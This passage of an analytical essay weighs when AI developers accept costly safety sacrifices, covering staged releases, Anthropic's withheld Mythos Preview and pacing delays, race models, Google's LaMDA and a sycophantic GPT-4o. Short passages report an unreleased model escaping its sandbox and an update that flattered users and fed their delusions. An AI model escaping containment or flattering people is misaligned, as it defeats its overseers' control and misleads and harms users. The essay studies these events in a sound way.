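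OpenAI gave up little money, because it had no commercial products at the time. Other researchers lost more, since they could not examine or build on the full model. The staged release also gave less than nine months of protection. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have helped, but the Brown model had been available for more than two months by then, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

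Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company later said that it did not want to speed up the development of AI abilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while Google was still keeping its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

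By holding back a model in 2022, Anthropic lost the chance to be first in what became an enormous market. But hardly anyone foresaw that market, and ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. So the loss Anthropic knowingly accepted was probably much smaller than the loss it suffered. The decision is good evidence that the company would give up a head start, but not that it would have given up billions of dollars.

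### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to sell it to the general public, even though its system card described the model as substantially better than any the company had trained before at software engineering, reasoning, office work and research. It was the first model for which Anthropic had published a system card without a general commercial release.

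The reason was mainly cybersecurity. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. A technical post Anthropic published alongside the card gave examples, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, wrote two in several hundred attempts.

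Defenders need time to benefit from a dual-use skill like this because they have to write, test and install each repair. When Anthropic announced the model, the makers of the affected software had repaired less than 1% of the flaws it had found. A general release would have given attackers the tool at the same time as defenders.

Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations. It promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work.

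Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, did not require any of this. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the card that its decision against general release did not stem from the policy. Under the policy, it assessed catastrophic risks as remaining low. It also concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The decision is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic would give up voluntarily. The policy as written would also have allowed a sale that Anthropic considered too dangerous.

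Anthropic also briefly delayed its own use of the model. Because of worrying early signs in training, the company held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time before giving staff wide access, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24. Anthropic acknowledged that it discovered problems in its safety processes after internal use had started.

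The limited release was a large loss for customers because it withheld all of the model's skills over the danger of one. A company that wanted help with ordinary programming or data analysis could not buy it. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, with filters on cybersecurity and biology. This gave most of the public the ordinary skills without the dangerous ones. The delay gave partners time to look for flaws and Anthropic time to build the filters.

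### Other explanations for the limited release

A shortage of chips could explain the model's high price, but not why Anthropic limited paying customers to cybersecurity work or gave away $100 million of use, enough for 800 billion output tokens. Anthropic may have lacked the chips to serve everyone. A draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run, and the company was still citing limited capacity when it launched Fable 5 in June. But a company that is only short of chips can charge more or ration use, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5.

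It does affect how much Anthropic lost. If its chips were already busy, selling Mythos Preview would have meant selling less of something else:

income given up ≈ chips needed × (income per chip from Mythos Preview − income per chip from other models)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of chips earned $10 million a week running older models and would have earned $14 million running Mythos Preview. Over nine weeks, Anthropic would have given up the difference of $36 million, rather than the full $126 million that Mythos Preview would have earned on those chips. Anthropic has published no figures of this kind, so the real loss is unknown.

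Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. A model that its maker calls too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and critics had accused OpenAI of seeking such attention with GPT-2. The free credits may also have worked as a trial offer to some of the world's largest software buyers. Still, a company can benefit from publicity about a danger it also takes seriously, and Mythos Preview's cyber skills were real. In outside tests later used to compare the two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws but did not match it.

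OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with filters, and Anthropic might have done the same with its own model in April, using cruder filters than it had in June. If so, the limited release was more cautious than necessary, but it was still a sacrifice, because Anthropic withheld a finished model that it knew was better than anything it sold, and gave safety as the main reason. Scarce computing power and good publicity probably made the decision easier.

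### Interruptions that the developer did not plan

The US government's directive of June 12, 2026 had a harsher effect than any of these choices. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just launched, and customers had no access for at least 18 days. That is much shorter than nine weeks, but some customers had already started to rely on the models, whereas nobody outside the partner organisations had ever relied on Mythos Preview.

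Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so the weeks of lost availability do not measure its caution.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model safely. The pause can count as a knowing sacrifice, since OpenAI could presumably have continued training. But the escape made continuing riskier for the company too, because another one could damage its systems or reputation, so the pause is weaker evidence of caution than a delay without such an incident would be.

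### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic says it has now made a delay of that kind. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, describes what the company was doing about it and covers four separate delays, which news reports partly conflated.

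Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work such as alignment.

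Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause will last until the classifiers improve, with no set end date. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pretrain, although Johnson describes it as a delay in releasing a finished model.

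In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model. The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes. Anthropic may be asking for a law because a company that waits alone bears a loss that its rivals don't.

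The release pause is the most obvious sacrifice among these delays, because Anthropic could otherwise have launched the models. It is also a change from June, when the company released Fable 5 at once behind filters it knew were too broad. This time it is holding models back until the filters are better. It may have decided that broader filters would not be enough, since a filter can block a lot of harmless work and still miss a skilled attacker.

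Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word about the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation and would have spent its time and chips on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The staff transfer is better evidence that the delay is real, because a company following its normal schedule would have no need to take 100 people off the teams that make its models more capable.

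Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside pressure forces its decisions in ways that are not obvious. His view seems fair, and it is a reason to judge each decision separately.

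*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have expected the delays to hurt sales very little, or to lead to regulation that would slow rivals too. But the shares had fallen below their original sale price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

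### How much a six-week training delay slows progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, using its model of how AI development speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median slowdown of only two to three days and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

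The estimate is so low because it assumes research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can still run small experiments, find better training methods and improve existing models through post-training. When the large training run starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Anthropic mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from the new model if it had arrived sooner.

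A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows what the estimate implies:

days of progress lost = length of delay × share of research speed lost

2.5 = 42 × 6%

Anthropic would lose the same two to three days if its research ran about 6% slower for six weeks. The slowdown would be larger if the new model were an unusually good researcher, or if transferring 100 staff slowed the remaining teams.

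Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give further reasons to expect a training delay to have a small effect. They examined a shared limit on how well pretrained models can predict text, an idea from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, but much of their argument also applies to delays. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that post-training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods during the limit and could catch up very quickly once it ended. They still favour the limit because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time.

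In the passage about pretraining, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, losing the full six weeks would halve its lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic will make up nearly all of the lost time, and its technical lead will shrink by days. The low estimate therefore makes both the sacrifice and the benefit to everyone else smaller. Anthropic could still lose more in sales than in technical progress, because customers may get the next model weeks late, even if it is a better one.

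The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. The company wanted time to secure the weights and improve alignment before training a more capable model, and six weeks of that work may be valuable even if the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only three days. Whether six weeks is enough will depend on what the staff achieve, and Anthropic has not yet published any results. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying he is willing to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

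### Why a two-week wait could slow progress more

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, even though the wait is shorter. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how such a wait would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

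| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts six weeks later | Dangerous abilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Unlike the training delay, which happens once, the wait applies to every new frontier model, so researchers are always working with a slightly older assistant and the lost time adds up. If AI ability doubled every 90 days and the speed of research depended entirely on the ability of the model doing it, always using the model from 14 days earlier would lengthen each doubling to about 99 days. After three doublings, researchers would be about four weeks behind. People and computing also limit research, so this example shows only how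 a two-week wait can cause a delay of more than two weeks.

The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only a little weaker than the new one. Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two before the most critical abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock contrast this with their own results, in which even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

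These figures all come from the same group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The project also generously assumed that waits of 60 to 90 days would apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Anthropic's trial covers new frontier models, and a company could improve an existing model many times without calling it new.

Earlier, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) predicted that capping the compute used for capabilities research would slow progress immediately, while deployment delays would have more of their effect later. Anthropic has not announced such a cap. Most of the benefit of its 14-day delay therefore depends on keeping the delay for years, or at least through several generations of models, and so far the company has agreed only to an experiment.

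## How competition and customers affect whether a sacrifice lasts

Competitors may overtake a developer that holds back, and its customers may prefer a product with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's rivals, for example, are free to skip its 14-day wait.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of pressure from rivals, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

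| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with skimping on safety |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind losing to a rival) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

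Take two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the races anyway, and in those its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays until s falls to 0.5. The general formula, with s capped at 1, gives the same answer:

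s = µ ÷ (e × n) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5

The race now ends in disaster half the time, and neither team has gained an advantage, because both cut safety by the same amount. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had stayed at total safety, each would still have won half the races, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

With more teams, each team wins less often, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness and has more reason to cut safety. The table shows the chance of disaster with µ and e still at 1, where the risk is the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

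| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Teams know their own capability, or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous because the stronger team can then choose only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose two teams learn that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.3, the weaker team could win by setting its own just below 0.2, and at maximum enmity it would prefer a small chance of success to none. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, it could choose 0.7.

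Adding teams does not always make the race more dangerous. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

The result about knowledge is less secure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck, so that the more capable side does not always win. In their model, cutting safety for a small edge is often not worth the risk of an accident, and openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a small lead almost decides the race. They point out in *Information in Risky Technology Races* that top AI laboratories regularly publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, which the 2013 model does not predict. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two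 firms change speed throughout the race and also found that secrecy can do harm. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking a shared slowdown.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines what one careful company can achieve alone. It models the period between AI that can do machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months when a common rule slows them all. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and much of the safety benefit is lost. But Gan set the strength of competition to produce an assumed racing speed, so the model can't show that competition drives real companies.

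### When safety becomes cheaper

In the 2013 model, a team always gains the same amount of speed by giving up a unit of safety. Research can change this tradeoff. For example, OpenAI mixed pre-training text into InstructGPT's training and recovered most of the performance the model had lost on tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this kind of research, which improves a safe design's performance so that developers give up less by choosing it.

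Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tradeoff into a formula:

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster. Odds of 9 to 1 would fall to 4.5 to 1, raising the chance of disaster from 10% to about 18%. If θ is zero, better performance doesn't lower the odds. Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low or even negative in markets, such as self-driving cars, where buyers reward only products that are both capable and safe.

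Research that reduces the risk at a given level of performance doesn't always make products safer. A model by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains, includes risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company accepts a 10% risk to reach a certain level of performance, and new research cuts the risk at that level to 5%. The company can keep the lower risk, or it can build a more powerful system until the risk is back at 10%. If its rivals build more powerful systems, it may feel it has to follow. The lower risk is sure to last only when extra performance has become too expensive to pursue.

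Developers of filters can similarly use a more accurate classifier either to catch more misuse or to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic presented its finer biology filter for Fable 5 mainly as a way to answer more questions. This shows how a developer can use safety research to win back customers, though it isn't necessarily risk compensation.

### LaMDA and Bard

Google had a capable chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, well before ChatGPT. Its developers wanted to offer it to outsiders, at least in a limited form, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Fox Business. Managers refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Two of its leading researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

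Google held back LaMDA, a system its own staff wanted to release, and gave safety as one reason. But executives also feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product. If so, Google gave up less than it seems in hindsight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, later took the opposite view and called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", in the words of ITPro's headline.

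At a staff meeting in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders still defended their caution. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that they worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong. Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur, though he also wanted to get language models into real products.

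That same month, senior leaders declared a "code red". *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, reports that afterwards Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested that a fairness score of 80% or 85%, instead of 99%, might be enough for a launch, though child safety still required 100%. In March 2023, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which team members had concluded that the new chatbot, Bard, was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai disputes having made the decision alone and says a group of senior leaders saw the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails.

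Google kept some of its caution. In February, Pichai (2023) announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard would go to trusted testers before the public and would run on a small version of LaMDA. Google called Bard an "early experiment" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Google was working much faster than before. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that a legal review could start and end in a day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

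This is roughly what the race model predicts. Google saw from ChatGPT that it had lost its lead, and within weeks it accepted more risk. But ChatGPT also showed that people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, and the model includes neither factor. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive flaws in products labelled as experiments. If Google had mainly feared for its reputation, ChatGPT made releasing a chatbot less risky as well as more urgent.

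### ChatGPT's agreeable versions

In the LaMDA case, a rival's success ended a restriction. OpenAI's trouble with an overly agreeable ChatGPT shows more directly how customers' behaviour can work against a safer product.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

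Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people in the trial were more likely to come back every day to the version OpenAI later withdrew. Keeping that version would probably have increased use, but the public was mocking it, so keeping it could also have damaged the company.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. In October, according to the New York Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company was under its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

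This is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure to undo a safety improvement, but weaker evidence that it did so. The account comes from employees who saw the message. OpenAI relaxed its mental health restrictions around then and released the warmer GPT-5.1 in November. But a chatbot can be friendly and still tell people they are wrong, so OpenAI may have won users back without restoring the dangerous behaviour.

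The case also shows that usage is a poor measure of what customers lose, because a person may use a chatbot more than ever after it has drawn them into a delusion.

### The cases compared

The table covers the main choices whose outcome is reasonably clear, so it leaves out those too recent to judge, such as Anthropic's delays of November 2026. "Ahead" means the developer was at or near the front of its market at the time.

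| Choice | Loss | Who bore most of it | Visible to customers? | Developer ahead? | Known plan for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held** | | | | | |
| Not grading written reasoning (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Probably small | The developers | No | Yes | None |
| Leaving cyber practice out of Opus models | Small | Security professionals | Partly | Yes | None |
| Limiting help with frontier AI research in Fable 5 | Small | Rival developers | Not at first | Yes | None |
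| Leaving viruses out of Evo 2 | Large in one field | Virologists | Yes | Unclear | None |
| Withholding voice copying (OpenAI) | Large | People who need a copied voice | Yes | No | Consent checks and a list of blocked voices |
| **Narrowed** | | | | | |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Large | General customers | Yes | Yes | Better safeguards |
| Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity filters | Large in two fields | Biologists and security specialists | Yes | Yes | More precise filters |
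| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions | Unknown | Users not at risk | Partly | Yes | None |
| Making ChatGPT less agreeable | Unknown | Users who liked the older model | Yes | Yes | None |
| **Dropped** | | | | | |
| Keeping LaMDA from the public | Large in hindsight | Google | Hardly | At first | None |
| Holding back the first Claude | Large in hindsight | Anthropic | No | At first | None |
| Staged release of GPT-2 | Small | Outside researchers | Yes | At first | Larger versions in stages |
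| Turning off memory in ChatGPT agent | Unknown | All users | Yes | Unclear | None |
| Storing all Fable 5 data for 30 days | Large for some | Banks, hospitals and law firms | Yes | Yes | None at first |

Three of the five choices that held sacrificed little performance. The other two were Arc Institute's exclusion of viruses from Evo 2's training data and OpenAI's decision on voice copying. Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, so it could not have added the viruses to copies people already had. OpenAI's decision is a better counterexample, because the company could have reversed it at any time and competitors were already selling the feature.

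Whether a sacrifice lasts seems to depend as much on who bears the loss as on its size. Anthropic's finer biology filter helped the general public much more than it helped professional biologists. But a small group can get a restriction lifted if it spends enough, as regulated businesses probably did with the data storage rule.

Customers can't complain about a performance loss they don't know about, which may help explain why the rule against grading reasoning has survived. But outsiders also couldn't see when developers accidentally broke that rule. When users discovered the hidden limits on AI research in Fable 5, Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day but kept the limits.

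Fourteen publicised cases can't establish causes. Anthropic or OpenAI made 12 of these choices, so any pattern may reflect the habits of two companies. Several factors also occur together. For instance, the developers that were ahead had the most dangerous models and published the most about them. The table omits sacrifices that companies made and abandoned in secret, and careful companies that failed before anyone noticed their caution. If competition often ends sacrifices early, these omissions make sacrifices look more durable than they are. The table would also omit restraint that companies have kept up for years without publicity, which would make sacrifices look less durable.

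### Does restraint need a lead?

One reading of this record is that sacrifices last only when the developer gives up little or is ahead of its competitors. The best evidence is LaMDA, the first Claude and GPT-2. Each was held back while its developer was at or near the front of the field, and released after someone else had put out something comparable. A company can use its lead to spend more time on safety, but only while the lead lasts. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead".

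An experiment gives this reading some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step ahead. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

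The researchers found these patterns only after the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The effect also seems to have disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice. The game only loosely resembles the situation of AI companies, because each player's risk fell on that player alone.

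Anthropic was ahead when it narrowed Fable 5's filters and relaxed its data rule, so a lead alone is not enough to make a sacrifice last. A small advantage may even be harmful. Jensen and colleagues found that giving one competitor cheaper computing can make a race more dangerous at first, and makes it reliably safe only when the others can barely compete.

Another view is that safety itself wins customers and staff. The best evidence about customers is InstructGPT, which was a better product for most of them. Microsoft's experience in early 2023 also supports this view. It put a chatbot into its Bing search engine ahead of Google, but soon had to limit the length of conversations because users reported disturbing replies. Around then, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reminded employees that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned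 users' trust.

The evidence about staff is more evenly balanced, since a company can lose people it wants to keep whether or not it is cautious. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google because it was too cautious for them. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, left in February 2023 because Google refused to deal with ethical problems openly.

The first reading fits more of the cases. Safety sells when it protects buyers from something they dislike, such as invented facts or a car crash. It sells poorly when users enjoy the risky behaviour, as with flattery, or when the danger is to other people, as with biological weapons.

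But even a company with no interest in pleasing customers has a reason to hold back if it could be among the victims. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. A country that rushes to build superintelligence faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and one that lets the other rush ahead faces a 60% chance. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. Each country does better to rush if it expects the other to, and may well do better to wait if it expects the other to wait.

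Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for two firms that care only about profit. When the risk of a shared disaster is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, neither has reason to keep racing. The firms in this model agree on how large the risk is, but real companies do not. A company that thinks the risk is small will keep racing whatever the others do, and more cautious companies must then decide how far they are willing to fall behind.

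## How promises, outside checks and laws affect whether a sacrifice lasts

A company can decide how far behind its rivals it is willing to fall, and publish that decision, before competition forces it to choose. Many developers have done this in a safety framework, which is a set of published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

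A written promise helps because the company sets the trigger for a sacrifice before it has a finished product at stake. The promise can also name who decides, so that a team close to a launch can't decide alone. If the company later backs out, it has to change a public text, and critics can compare the two versions.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the company's tests, an early version of these classifiers increased the computing needed to run Claude by nearly a quarter, so the policy probably did lead Anthropic to accept a sacrifice. But the policy did not require Anthropic's much larger sacrifice of April 2026, when the company withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

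### Anthropic's promise to stop

In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

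Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3 and its updates |
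|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic won't train or deploy the model | No promise to stop, though Anthropic remains free to |
| What if rivals have weaker safeguards? | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Will it protect future models' weights from theft by governments? | Yes, at higher levels of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
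| When does automated AI research trigger stricter rules? | When a model can replace an entry-level researcher | When models can replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress |

The old promise was weaker than it looked. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a footnote in the second, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

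Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The thresholds were also harder to apply than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies finish only after a more powerful model is available. No company can currently meet the strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable governments.

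Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some now expect it to work on safety only where this doesn't interfere much with its business. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin later included the policy change in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed that list (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

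Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic will find it easier to release a dangerous model now that doing so would no longer break a famous promise. A report that admits high risk while defending the release would draw much less attention than a pause. But they also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

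Their argument for honesty is sound, but accepting it means granting much of the critics' case. If a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it is about to require a sacrifice, the promise gives the least protection when that sacrifice would be largest. The timing of the third version supports this worry. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public log of the policy that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed that obligation.

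Something similar happened on a smaller scale in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover, the same month it brought the standard into force. Both changes may have been reasonable. Outsiders can at least judge them, because the log shows what changed and when.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its filters, in October 2026, almost three months early, which shows that it takes the roadmap seriously. But most of the goals are things to build. They require staff and computing, and a company can meet them all without delaying a model or making it less useful.

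Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training and releases. A developer can therefore show restraint without a promise, although nobody could have relied on that restraint beforehand.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has an explicit exception for competition. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

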